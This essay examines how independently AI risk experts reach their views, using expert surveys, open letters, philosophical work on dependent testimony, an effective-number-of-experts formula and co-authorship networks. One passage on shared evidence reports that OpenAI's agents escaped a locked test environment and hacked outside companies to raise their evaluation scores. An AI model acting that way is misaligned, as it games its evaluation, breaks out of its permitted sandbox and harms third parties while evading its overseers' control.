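# Measuring intellectual dependence among AI risk experts

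## What agreement about AI risk is there, and what would make it less than independent?

When experts agree on something a listener cannot check, the weight of their agreement depends on how independently they reached it. The philosopher Barnett illustrates this in *Belief Dependence* with a logic exam. A student who cannot solve a problem peeks at the papers of three classmates who are about equally good at logic. Anna has answered not-p, and Beth and Chad have answered p. With two reliable sources against one, the student should go with p. But if the student saw Chad copy from Beth, the two-to-one count no longer gives any reason to favour p.

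Many experts on the dangers of artificial intelligence believe that advanced AI carries an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Many others think the danger is remote or the question is badly posed. Each side can list many accomplished people who agree with it, but the length of a list does not show how many of them reached their view independently. If a thousand people sign a statement about AI risk, all of them may have assessed the risk themselves, or a few dozen may have done so while the rest trusted their judgement.

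An AI risk expert here is anyone whom others cite as an expert on catastrophic risk from AI. The definition is deliberately loose because it follows how newspapers and governments use the word "expert". It covers four groups, which partly overlap.

### Four populations of experts

Alignment and safety researchers study how to keep AI systems doing what people intend, and many of them work at the companies that build the systems. They agree that the danger is serious but differ a good deal on how likely catastrophe is. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research filmed with current and former staff of the leading AI companies, Geoffrey Irving put the chance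 of extinction at about one half and Neel Nanda at 10% or more. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who describes experts as divided between those who see a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation and those who put it above 90%.

Some of the agreement in this population is a selection effect, because few people make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe unless they already think one is possible. The Palisade interviews have additional selection effects. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the interviews' makers concede that they approached people through their own contacts, that mostly those with something to say accepted, and that safety team members are over-represented.

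There are better numbers for machine-learning researchers at large. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed them four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024. It published the results of that round in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes them in detail. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The survey's best-known question concerns the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

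This is hardly a consensus on 10%. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) re-examined the 1,321 answers researchers gave to the same question in 2023 and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The 2024 respondents also split almost evenly on policy. Asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. They came closest to agreement on safety research, which 72% wanted to see increased.

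Critics object to how these surveys frame their questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part in the 2023 round because many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Critics also object that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that at least one survey should establish whether researchers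 have this concern, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than outsiders suppose. She has since answered objections to the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

The dispute over framing bears on independence as well as accuracy. If a questionnaire's wording pushes answers upward, all 1,580 respondents share the same error, even if they have never met. Wording can shift answers by decades. In the 2024 round, respondents' 50% date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans was 2042, but their 50% date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. The effect looks smaller for extinction, where the mean across all three wordings (18.2%) nearly equals the mean for the general wording. But all three wordings mention extinction or disempowerment, which is what Dietterich objects to.

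A survey that did not do so got very different results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses, collected in the summer of 2024 from people who had published AI papers, and included an open question about the one thing that most worried them. About 3% named existential risk, while malicious use, misuse and misinformation were each named by around 10%. 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or balance them. Portfolio points out that the two results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance on one form and write "misinformation" on the other. Both surveys also had low response rates, 10% and 7.6%, and people interested in the subject were presumably more likely to answer.

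AI ethics researchers study harms that existing systems already cause, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to workers. They mainly agree on priorities, putting these harms before speculative ones. It is hard to say how they divide on the probability of catastrophe, because the large surveys have mostly left them out. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that AI Impacts left out the field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, and neither is among the six venues in the latest round. O'Donovan and colleagues did survey social scientists who study AI, but do not report their answers separately.

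The remaining group is forecasters. Some are AI specialists, and others are superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They tend to agree that AI will matter enormously. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median expert on a standing panel of the Forecasting Research Institute expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. But superforecasters and domain experts differ by roughly a factor of ten in their estimates of extinction risk.

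### What signatures record

Joint statements draw signers from across these populations and yield the most quotable agreement. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading academic researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signers of such a statement don't give a probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% can both honestly sign.

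"Pacing the Frontier", a letter of July 2026, is worded loosely enough that people who disagree could sign it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that its signatories included senior executives. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it does not ask anyone to slow down now. The Decoder observed that the signatories do not agree with each other. Soares complained that readers will take the phrase "address emerging risks" to mean today's security failures, while many signatories mean the end of human control. thezvi, who supports the letter, concedes that the ambiguity is deliberate and thinks it was necessary to get so many people to sign.

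The letter is therefore good evidence that many people inside the companies want the option of a slowdown, but weaker evidence that they agree on how great the danger is. It also doesn't show what those who did not sign think. In a count that thezvi reproduces, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Of the 1,134 signatories that *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied from the website on the day of publication, 267 were anonymous, which makes the ties among signatories harder to trace.

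### Three forms of dependence

Two experts are dependent, in the sense used here, if knowing one's opinion would help an observer predict the other's, even if the observer already knew the truth. The observer must know the truth because competent people often agree simply by being right. An observer with the answer key to the logic exam can predict that two good students will both get an easy problem right, and seeing Beth's answer barely improves that prediction. But if Chad copies from Beth, seeing her answers helps a lot in predicting his, especially where she is wrong.

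Copying is only one way that agreement can be less than independent. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) give the example of a patient who receives the same diagnosis from two doctors. The doctors may have used the same test results (shared evidence), or one may have passed information to the other (direct communication). They may also have had similar training (shared background), which makes them reliable or unreliable on the same cases.

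Views about AI risk sometimes clearly rest on shared evidence. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on an evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, until then a leading proponent of acceleration, afterwards said that the world might have to pace AI development. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after the disclosure, and some of those who publicly supported it cited the incident. If the incident turns out to be a poor guide to how more capable systems will behave, everyone who became more worried because of it will have moved too far in the same direction. Sceptics who all take comfort from the same unimpressive model run the same risk of a shared error.

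Direct communication between experts is easier to spot than to interpret. The Los Angeles Times reported that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Hubinger echoed him the same week: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, then spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Coxon's statement clearly influenced the timing of the later two and some of Hubinger's wording. It may not have influenced their opinions, since a person can hold a view for years before an occasion prompts them to state it.

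Experts sometimes communicate as part of a study's design. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which participants typically see a summary of the group's answers before they answer again. After three rounds, its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. A financial loss of over 100 billion dollars was enough to count as catastrophic. The feedback may well have improved the final answers, but it also means that they are not 272 separate judgements.

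Experts who have never been in contact can still lack independence because they share a background. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, all using the same fallible rule, and one person who uses an equally reliable rule based on head movements. The millions contribute only one method, even though none of them copied a neighbour. In AI, a shared premise can have the same effect as the shared rule. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who think human-level general AI is inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, against 1% of those who do not. For worries about hype, the figures were 2% and 10%. This one belief therefore helps predict both kinds of worry, though the survey cannot establish which attitude came first.

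All three forms of dependence can produce the same pattern of agreement, which makes them hard to measure separately. Pilditch and colleagues give the example of three sources who report the same thing. We can't tell from the correlation among their reports whether they shared evidence, conferred or trained together. Anthropic's high rate of signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" is similarly ambiguous. Its staff may have seen the same internal results on AI systems that help to build their successors. They may have persuaded one another, with their chief executive's name already on the list. Or the company may attract people who were already worried. Each of these would produce a cluster of signatures at one employer, as would differences between employers in how free staff felt to sign.

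The three forms of dependence need different corrections. If two doctors relied on the same test and the laboratory finds that it mixed up the samples, both lose the grounds for their opinion, and a new test may correct them. A new test helps much less if both doctors learned to misread it in the same way. If one doctor merely repeated the other, the patient needs to find out which doctor gave the opinion first and what that doctor knew.

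### Why the measurement needs proxies

Ideally, an observer would know the error correlation between experts, which is how strongly their errors go together on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Computing it requires knowing the truth, because an error is the difference between an estimate and the truth. This is routine for two weather forecasters, because their forecasts can be checked against the weather each day, and after a year there are hundreds of pairs of errors to compare.

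The main question about AI risk is whether advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Nobody knows the answer, and the question concerns one outcome rather than a long series of them. Without the answer, we can't tell whether experts agree because they see the truth or because they share a mistake.

Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Newer models clustered more tightly than older ones. They may have more training text in common, including published polls of experts, or their developers may use similar methods to shape their answers. Kauk also allows that newer models may better understand what such systems can do. He thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts,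 forecasters or the like. But the narrow spread alone doesn't show why the models agree.

A wide spread of estimates doesn't prove independence either. The machine-learning researchers gave estimates from 0% to 70%, but one misleading question could have raised them all by 5 points, or one reassuring assumption the researchers picked up as students could have lowered them all.

Researchers will eventually be able to measure experts' errors on questions about nearer events. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that by 2040 AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts said 81% and another quarter said only 30%. But someone who misjudges the pace of mathematics won't necessarily misjudge extinction risk in the same direction.

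Nobody can observe how far experts' errors on the main question are correlated, so an investigator has to use proxies. Co-authorship is a proxy for direct communication, and common citations are a proxy for shared evidence. Common employers, funders, teachers and reading lists give some indication of shared background. These proxies record only opportunities for dependence. Two people can write ten papers together and still disagree about extinction, and two people who have never met may have taken their whole opinion from the same book.

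## How much does a further expert's agreement add when the experts are not independent?

Suppose a listener knows that one expert believes a claim and then hears that a second expert believes it too. The second expert's agreement adds support only if that expert was more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. The philosopher Alvin Goldman showed this in *Experts* (2001) with a short probability argument. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, because they are right whenever the guru is. But someone who has already heard the guru's view gains no further evidence by hearing the same view from any number of followers.

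Goldman's argument compares likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and a listener who receives the evidence multiplies the odds on the claim by it. If experts X and Y both believe the claim, the ratio for the pair is the ratio for X alone multiplied by this fraction:

P(Y believes the claim, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes the claim, given that X does and it is false)

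This fraction measures how much Y's agreement adds. Y's agreement supports the claim only if the fraction is greater than 1. For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and the follower adds nothing. The same is true of someone who follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

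Suppose two experts, Beth and Chad, are each right 80% of the time. Beth accepts a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so her acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 4. If Chad works independently, his agreement multiplies the ratio by another 4, to 16. If he always copies Beth, the ratio stays at 4. If he copies her at random half the time and works independently otherwise, then once Beth has accepted the claim, he accepts it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if it is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. His agreement then multiplies the ratio by 1.5, to 6.

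| How often Chad copies Beth | Chance he agrees with her if the claim is true | Chance he agrees with her if it is false | Likelihood ratio for the pair | Confidence of a listener who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 20% | 16 | 94% |
| 10% of the time | 82% | 28% | 11.7 | 92% |
| 50% of the time | 90% | 60% | 6 | 86% |
| 90% of the time | 98% | 92% | 4.3 | 81% |
| Always | 100% | 100% | 4 | 80% |

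Chad is right 80% of the time in every row, so a test of his accuracy alone would not reveal how much he copies.

Chad's disagreement, unlike his agreement, counts in full, because he cannot have copied Beth if he rejects a claim she accepts. His rejection is four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, no matter how often he copies her, unless he always does. It therefore exactly cancels her acceptance. As long as copying is the only link between members of a group, a member who disagrees with the others gives a listener more evidence than one who agrees. This applies both to a researcher at a safety organisation who is relaxed about AI risk and to one at a sceptical laboratory who is worried about it.

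A listener can seldom see whether Y copied X, and has to judge from how Y came to the opinion. Goldman describes two ways Y could have avoided X's mistake. Y may have formed the opinion without relying on X, as a second eyewitness does, or a scientist who runs a separate experiment. Or Y may have heard X's reasons, thought of objections that X had missed, and found that the objections failed. Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that listeners may presume independence until they have evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have often learned from the same third person.

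Applying Goldman's condition to AI risk means asking whether an expert would have disagreed with the leading figures if those figures had been wrong. Researchers can't test this directly for the claim that AI is dangerous, because they can't rerun the field's history in a world where it isn't. But leading figures also make smaller claims, and when one turns out to be false, a researcher can count how many of their associates had accepted it.

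### Followers who choose whom to follow

David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not always true and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a cold day. Several sensible people who know her record repeat the prediction. Even if they forecast poorly themselves, they may be good at judging forecasters, and their trust is evidence that she is worth listening to. On this view, Goldman is wrong to treat the listener's probabilities as fixed, because the listener is still learning how good the forecaster is.

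Coady is right about listeners who are unsure of the leader, but followers can add only limited support in this way. Suppose a leader is equally likely to be a real expert, who is right 80% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. Her word alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. If a follower who never examines the claim itself, but who backs 90% of real experts and 30% of guessers, backs her, the ratio rises to about 2.6. More followers who assess her separately can bring the ratio closer to 4 but not above it, because 4 is the ratio her word would have if listeners already knew she was a real expert.

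The example also satisfies Goldman's condition. The follower repeats the leader's claim 67% of the time when it is true and 47% when it is false, because guessers make a larger share of the false claims than of the true ones. Goldman and Coady therefore disagree less than they seem to, since a follower's agreement adds something only for a listener who doesn't already know how reliable the leader is.

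Coady's reply makes it important to study how followers choose their leaders. If people came to trust a well-known AI researcher because they had checked her earlier predictions, or if they have dropped others whose predictions failed, their endorsements are evidence of her competence. Her popularity is only weak evidence of competence if they chose her because she already held their view. Followers may also have copied one another. Coady draws on the economics of information cascades, in which people who decide in turn imitate those before them and disregard their own knowledge.

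### Checking a source and sharing a method

In a 2013 paper that Barnett examines at length, Jennifer Lackey rejects the idea that a completely dependent opinion counts for nothing. She restricts the question to peers, people with the same evidence and intellectual ability, and distinguishes critical reliance on a source from blind reliance. Agreement from a person who relies critically adds something, because that person assesses whether the source is reliable, watches for contrary evidence and compares the claim with what they already believe. A person who merely parrots the source adds nothing, but Lackey considers that person irrational and therefore not a peer. She concludes that we can explain both cases without any rule about dependence.

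A numerical example supports her point about critical reliance. Suppose Chad starts from Beth's answer and catches half of her mistakes without changing any of her correct answers. He then agrees with all of her right answers and half of her wrong ones, so his agreement doubles the ratio from 4 to 8. That is more than his agreement added when he copied her half the time and worked alone otherwise. Lackey makes a related point about experts who share only part of their grounds. In an example from Alves and Posselt, two specialists form an opinion from the same new book, and each also draws on their own expertise. A listener who hears both has more reason to believe them than a listener who hears only one.

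Checking another expert's answer makes agreement more informative only if the check can change the answer. Barnett points out that if we know Chad goes over every answer he takes from Beth but never alters one, his agreement adds nothing. For AI risk, a researcher would need to know how often people who read a well-known argument closely reject it.

Barnett also disputes Lackey's treatment of blind copying. Two people can be peers in rationality (equally likely to reason well) or in accuracy (equally likely to be right). If Chad blindly copies Beth, he is less rational than she is but exactly as accurate. Most listeners judge experts by how often they are right, and anyone who does so still needs a rule against counting Chad's answer in addition to Beth's.

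Barnett's chicken-sexing case is a bigger problem for Lackey, because the millions who judge by the chicken's strut don't rely on one another and may all be perfectly rational. Their method is right 90% of the time, and Barnett stipulates that nobody misapplies it. A listener who hears one user say "male" should be 90% confident, and no more confident after hearing a million say it. If ten of these users were independent, their agreement would make the odds that the chicken is male about 3.5 billion to one. A researcher who looked only for copying, critical or blind, would find none here and would vastly overcount the independent opinions.

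Barnett's own account defines dependence in terms of prediction. One opinion is completely dependent on another if someone who knows how the two people work could be certain in advance that the one would accompany the other. Two opinions are completely independent if neither helps to predict the other once the truth is known. This covers the parrot and the chicken-sexers, as well as two students who never copy but share a teacher who explains some topics well and others badly. Suppose each student is right 95% of the time on the well-taught half of the problems and 65% on the rest, for an average of 80%. A listener who can't tell which kind of problem is on the exam should give their agreement a likelihood ratio of 10.6, instead of the 16 that full independence would give.

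Predictability needs to be used carefully as a measure of dependence, as two of Barnett's own examples show. In the first, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes down the opposite. Nobody could predict his answer with certainty, yet it adds nothing to hers because it differs only when the die makes it differ. So occasional disagreement doesn't prove that people think for themselves. In the second, Dawn asks three friends who work independently and adopts the majority answer. If each friend is right 80% of the time, Dawn is right about 90% of the time and is the best single person to ask. But her answer adds nothing for someone who has already heard from all three friends. An AI expert who forms a sensible view from surveys of other experts is in Dawn's position.

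Barnett also applies his account to persuasion. In his example, Beth invents an argument and convinces Chad, while Anna has an argument for the opposite view that she hasn't tried on anyone. How much Chad's agreement helps Beth's side depends on how likely he was to accept a good argument from her and how likely he was to accept a bad one. If Beth is so charismatic that she would have convinced him whether her argument was good or bad, her side is no stronger than Anna's.

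On this account, a researcher should measure, for each question, how well an expert's opinion can be predicted from the opinions of others. Barnett stresses that it is opinions that are dependent or independent, and that the terms apply only loosely to people. Two researchers may take their view of extinction from the same source yet independently estimate when human-level AI will arrive.

### The effective number of experts

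These arguments determine when a further opinion counts, but they don't provide a measure for large groups. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* observes that philosophers on both sides of a dispute over whether numbers matter had not estimated how much harm dependence does. Decision analysts, who advise on choices under uncertainty, had long had a measure of this called the effective number of experts, which is the number of fully independent experts who would provide as much information as the actual group.

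For experts of equal accuracy it follows from the variance of an average. Let n experts each estimate the same quantity. Each estimate is the truth plus an error, the errors average out to zero over many questions, and every expert's errors have the same variance, σ². Let ρ be the error correlation between any two experts. The sum of the n errors has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², where nσ² comes from the experts singly and the rest from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the group's average:

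σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

The average of m independent experts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number:

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the same expression and limit for experts who state probabilities. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown that the value of each additional dependent source can fall very quickly, and that even unlimited dependent sources may be worth far less than perfect information.

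| Error correlation (ρ) | 2 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,580 experts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,580 | none |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 9.2 | 50 | 94 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 2.7 | 3.26 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

With ρ = 0.3, ten experts count as 2.7 independent ones, a hundred as 3.26, and two hundred as 3.29. The column for 1,580 matches the number of respondents in AI Impacts' latest survey. Nobody knows how correlated their errors are, but even a correlation of 0.01, which few studies could detect, would make them equivalent to 94 independent experts. In a group that large, the effective number depends far more on ρ than on the number of respondents.

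The formula fits estimates on a continuous scale and is only approximate for yes-or-no opinions. For example, when Chad copies Beth half the time, the correlation between their errors is 0.5, so by the formula they are equivalent to 1.33 independent experts. Since the likelihood ratios of independent experts multiply, 1.33 experts with a ratio of 4 each should have a combined ratio of 4 to the power 1.33, or 6.3, compared with the exact answer of 6.

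Goldman argued that in a divided field, the smaller side can have the better evidence if its members are more reliable or more independent. By the formula, a hundred experts with ρ = 0.6 count as 1.66 independent ones, so three equally accurate experts with unrelated errors outweigh them. In Goldman's example, creationists would not deserve more credence than evolutionary scientists even if they outnumbered them, partly because he thinks creationists depend more on their opinion leaders.

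### What the discount does to a probability

Discounting experts' agreement about AI risk can raise or lower the listener's estimate of the risk, depending on their starting probability. In *Mixing Expert Opinion*, Weatherson (2021) derives a rule for two experts who have independent evidence, and whom the listener trusts enough to adopt the probability of either if they heard only that one. The combined odds are the product of the two experts' odds divided by the listener's starting odds.

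Suppose two experts both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, the median answer in AI Impacts' survey. If their evidence is independent, a listener who began at 1% should end at 55%, because each expert's evidence alone justified a tenfold increase. A listener who began at 50% should end at about 1%. If the experts are completely dependent, both listeners should stop at 10%. Dependence therefore makes the experts' agreement less alarming to the first listener and less reassuring to the second. It doesn't by itself support a critic's claim that the risk must be lower than worried experts say because they all think alike.

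Experts usually share only some of their evidence. Weatherson models this with a jar of ten marbles, one of which is secretly marked. One expert sees the jar and has to say how likely the marked marble is to be white. Someone then replaces some of the unmarked marbles and shows the jar to another expert. The more marbles are replaced, the further the two reports together move a listener who began at 50%, and the relationship is nearly linear. By Weatherson's approximation, if the experts share half their evidence and both say 80%, the listener should end up at about 87%. That is close to the 86% in the table for Chad copying half the time, though the dependence there comes from copying rather than shared evidence.

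Pilditch and colleagues work through a case in which the experts share all of their evidence. Alex and Jessie pass on weather reports that are each right 80% of the time, and the chance of a storm starts at 50%. When Alex says a storm is coming, the chance rises to 68%, since he is an imperfect messenger. Jessie's agreement raises it to 76% if she saw the same report and 82% if she saw a different one. More messengers for the same report would make the listener surer of its contents but could never raise the chance of a storm above 80%, a limit that two messengers with separate reports already exceed. Pilditch and colleagues cite experiments in which ordinary people fail to see how redundant shared evidence is, though people seem better at allowing for shared backgrounds. If listeners to the AI debate are like the participants, they will tend to give too much weight to several experts who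 all cite the same incident.

### Why the correlation must be between errors

The formula gives badly wrong results if ρ measures how similar experts' opinions are, although that would be much easier to measure than the correlation between their errors. Two independent experts who are each right 80% of the time give the same answer on 68% of questions, mostly because they are both right. On claims that are true half the time, their opinions have a correlation of 0.36, while their errors have a correlation of 0. Using 0.36 in the formula would count a hundred such experts as 2.7 independent experts instead of 100.

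The mistaken calculation would discount better experts even more. If each is right 95% of the time, independent experts agree on about 90% of questions, their opinions have a correlation of 0.81, and the calculation would reduce a hundred of them to the equivalent of 1.2, mistaking their accuracy for dependence. Any two reliable people's opinions are correlated, so Goldman, following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, asks only for independence given the truth. Kahn likewise defines ρ for a given outcome, so that it measures how much forecasts err together.

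Disagreement is also an unreliable measure of independence. If Chad copied Beth's answers on a randomly chosen 60% of yes-or-no questions and reversed them on the rest, the two would agree less often than independent experts who are each right 80% of the time, but his answers would add no information to hers.

Close agreement among researchers who are worried about AI risk, or among those who aren't, doesn't show that they share a mistake until someone has accounted for the agreement that comes from experts getting the answer right.

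### Experts in groups

Experts in a field are never all equally dependent on one another. Suppose a hundred experts belong to five groups of 20, with an error correlation of 0.6 within each group and none between groups. Each group counts as 20/(1 + 19 × 0.6), or 1.61, independent experts, and the five together count as about 8. Adding a 21st expert to one group raises that group's count from 1.6129 to 1.6154, a gain of about 0.0025. Adding an equally accurate expert whose errors are unrelated to everyone else's raises the total by 1, about 400 times as much.

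This holds only if the groups are independent of each other. If the errors of experts in different groups correlate at 0.2, the hundred experts count as only 3.5 independent ones, even though the groups are still easy to tell apart. A premise that all five groups accept could produce that correlation, as could a survey question that pushes all their answers the same way. A newcomer from outside the groups who accepts the same premise or answers the same question also adds much less than one independent expert would.

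How the listener combines the answers matters too. In the example of five equal groups, a plain average uses all the information the experts hold. But suppose 96 of the hundred experts belong to a single group with ρ = 0.6 and the other four are independent. The four count as 4 and the large group as 1.66, so together the experts hold as much information as 5.7 independent people. A plain average is worth only 1.8, because it gives the large group 96% of the weight. To recover the other 3.9, the listener has to average the 96 first and then give the result about 1.7 times the weight of a single outsider's answer. An average or median over a large survey can't do this unless someone has first worked out which experts belong to the same group.

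### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that the experts are equally accurate. When they are not, a weaker expert who makes the same kinds of mistake as a stronger one can add nothing, even if their opinions are far from identical. Suppose Chad's errors are typically twice the size of Beth's. With ρ = 0.5, the best estimate gives Chad's opinion no weight. With a higher ρ, his opinion is useful again, but only as a reason to adjust Beth's estimate away from his. If his estimate is well above Beth's, a shared error has probably pushed both estimates up, and his further, so the truth probably lies below hers.

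Few people would trust such a correction without excellent data on both experts, and Kahn warns that such weights are unstable when sources overlap heavily. Kahn's simulations suggest that simple averaging loses little when dependence is strong. With up to ten equally accurate forecasters, a rule that treated them as independent did as well as the full model when they were independent, but its scores fell steeply as ρ and the number of forecasters rose. Simple averaging caught up with the full model at ρ = 0.5.

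Some dependent experts provide stronger evidence when they agree than independent ones would. Barnett describes two contrarians who are each right five times in six and who disagree as often as that record allows. They are never wrong together, so when they agree they must be right. Their error correlation is −0.2, for which the formula gives 2.5 experts, greatly understating the strength of their agreement. Real cases will be less extreme, but two people with complementary skills, who seldom make mistakes on the same topics, have some of this advantage. So might a safety researcher and a sceptic who look for every chance to contradict each other. Testing a hypothesis twice with one instrument can also be better than testing it once with each of two, according to work by Bovens and Hartmann that Pilditch and colleagues cite. If the instrument's reliability is unknown, a repeated result makes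 it less likely that the instrument produces only noise, and this sometimes outweighs the benefit of a separate instrument.

The effective number also counts only the people a listener has heard from, and a list of those who agree omits anyone who had the chance to agree and declined. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) calculates the resulting error for computer systems that combine many sources. Suppose a source asserts a claim 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, and the claim starts with a probability of 20%. If two of three sources assert it, the probability should rise to about 39%. If two of six assert it, the probability should fall to about 0.1%, even though the number of assertions is the same. Open letters have the same problem because readers see the signatures but not the refusals. The correction applies only when silence reflects an opinion, which it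 does not for someone who never saw the letter or who feared for their job.

Pilditch and colleagues raise a deeper objection about sources who talk to one another. The standard tool for reasoning about dependent evidence is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the ones it directly affects, with a table of probabilities for each variable. It handles Alex and Jessie's weather reports well. In another case, the listener hears only from Danny, who has talked to both of them. Danny says "storm" 70% of the time when both say so, 30% when neither does, and 50% when they disagree. The network then puts the chance of a storm at 57% whether Alex and Jessie saw the same report or different ones. Pilditch and colleagues conclude that the network can reflect this difference only if the analyst writes it into Danny's table by hand.

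That conclusion is too strong. The two results coincide because of the particular numbers in Danny's table. If he said "storm" only when both friends did, the network would give 76% for a shared report and 82% for separate ones, with the same table used in both cases. Danny's table still describes how he in fact responds to his friends. But the network represents the listener's beliefs, not Danny's, so an analyst can't use it to work out how he ought to respond or whether he realises that his friends read the same report. To judge how far to trust Danny, the analyst must already know how well he allows for dependence.

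This problem arises many times over among AI researchers. They also talk back and forth, which creates loops that standard Bayesian networks don't permit, and no outsider knows about all of their conversations. The effective number avoids this difficulty because calculating it requires only the resulting correlation between the researchers' errors, not a model of the conversations, but it doesn't help us find that correlation.

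## What do co-authorship and citation networks show about AI risk researchers?

Anyone can look up whether two AI researchers have written a paper together or which works they both cite, but not how far their errors are correlated. Two teams have recently used authorship records to map AI safety research. Some of their headline figures are less informative than they seem when compared with what chance alone would produce.

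### How to build a co-authorship network

An analyst starts with a set of papers, treats each author as a point, and draws a link between any two people who have written a paper together. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cho wrote one paper, Ada and Ben wrote another, Cho and Dee a third, and Dee and Eli a fourth. This gives five links: Ada–Ben, Ada–Cho, Ben–Cho, Cho–Dee and Dee–Eli. The analyst can also weight each link by the number of joint papers, which gives Ada–Ben a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1.

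Papers with long author lists can dominate a co-authorship network. A paper with n authors creates n(n − 1)/2 links, so one paper with 100 authors creates 4,950, though many of those people may never have spoken to each other. Some analysts therefore give a link less weight the more authors the paper has.

Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. In a network where Ada, Ben and Cho work on AI safety and are all linked to one another, Dee and Eli work on AI ethics and are linked, and Cho is linked to Dee, four of the five links stay within a field, so homophily is 80%. The path length between two people is the number of links on the shortest route between them, which is three for Ada and Eli, through Cho and Dee. A broker lies on many of the shortest paths between two groups. Cho is the main broker, because four of the six safety–ethics pairs can reach each other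 only through Cho.

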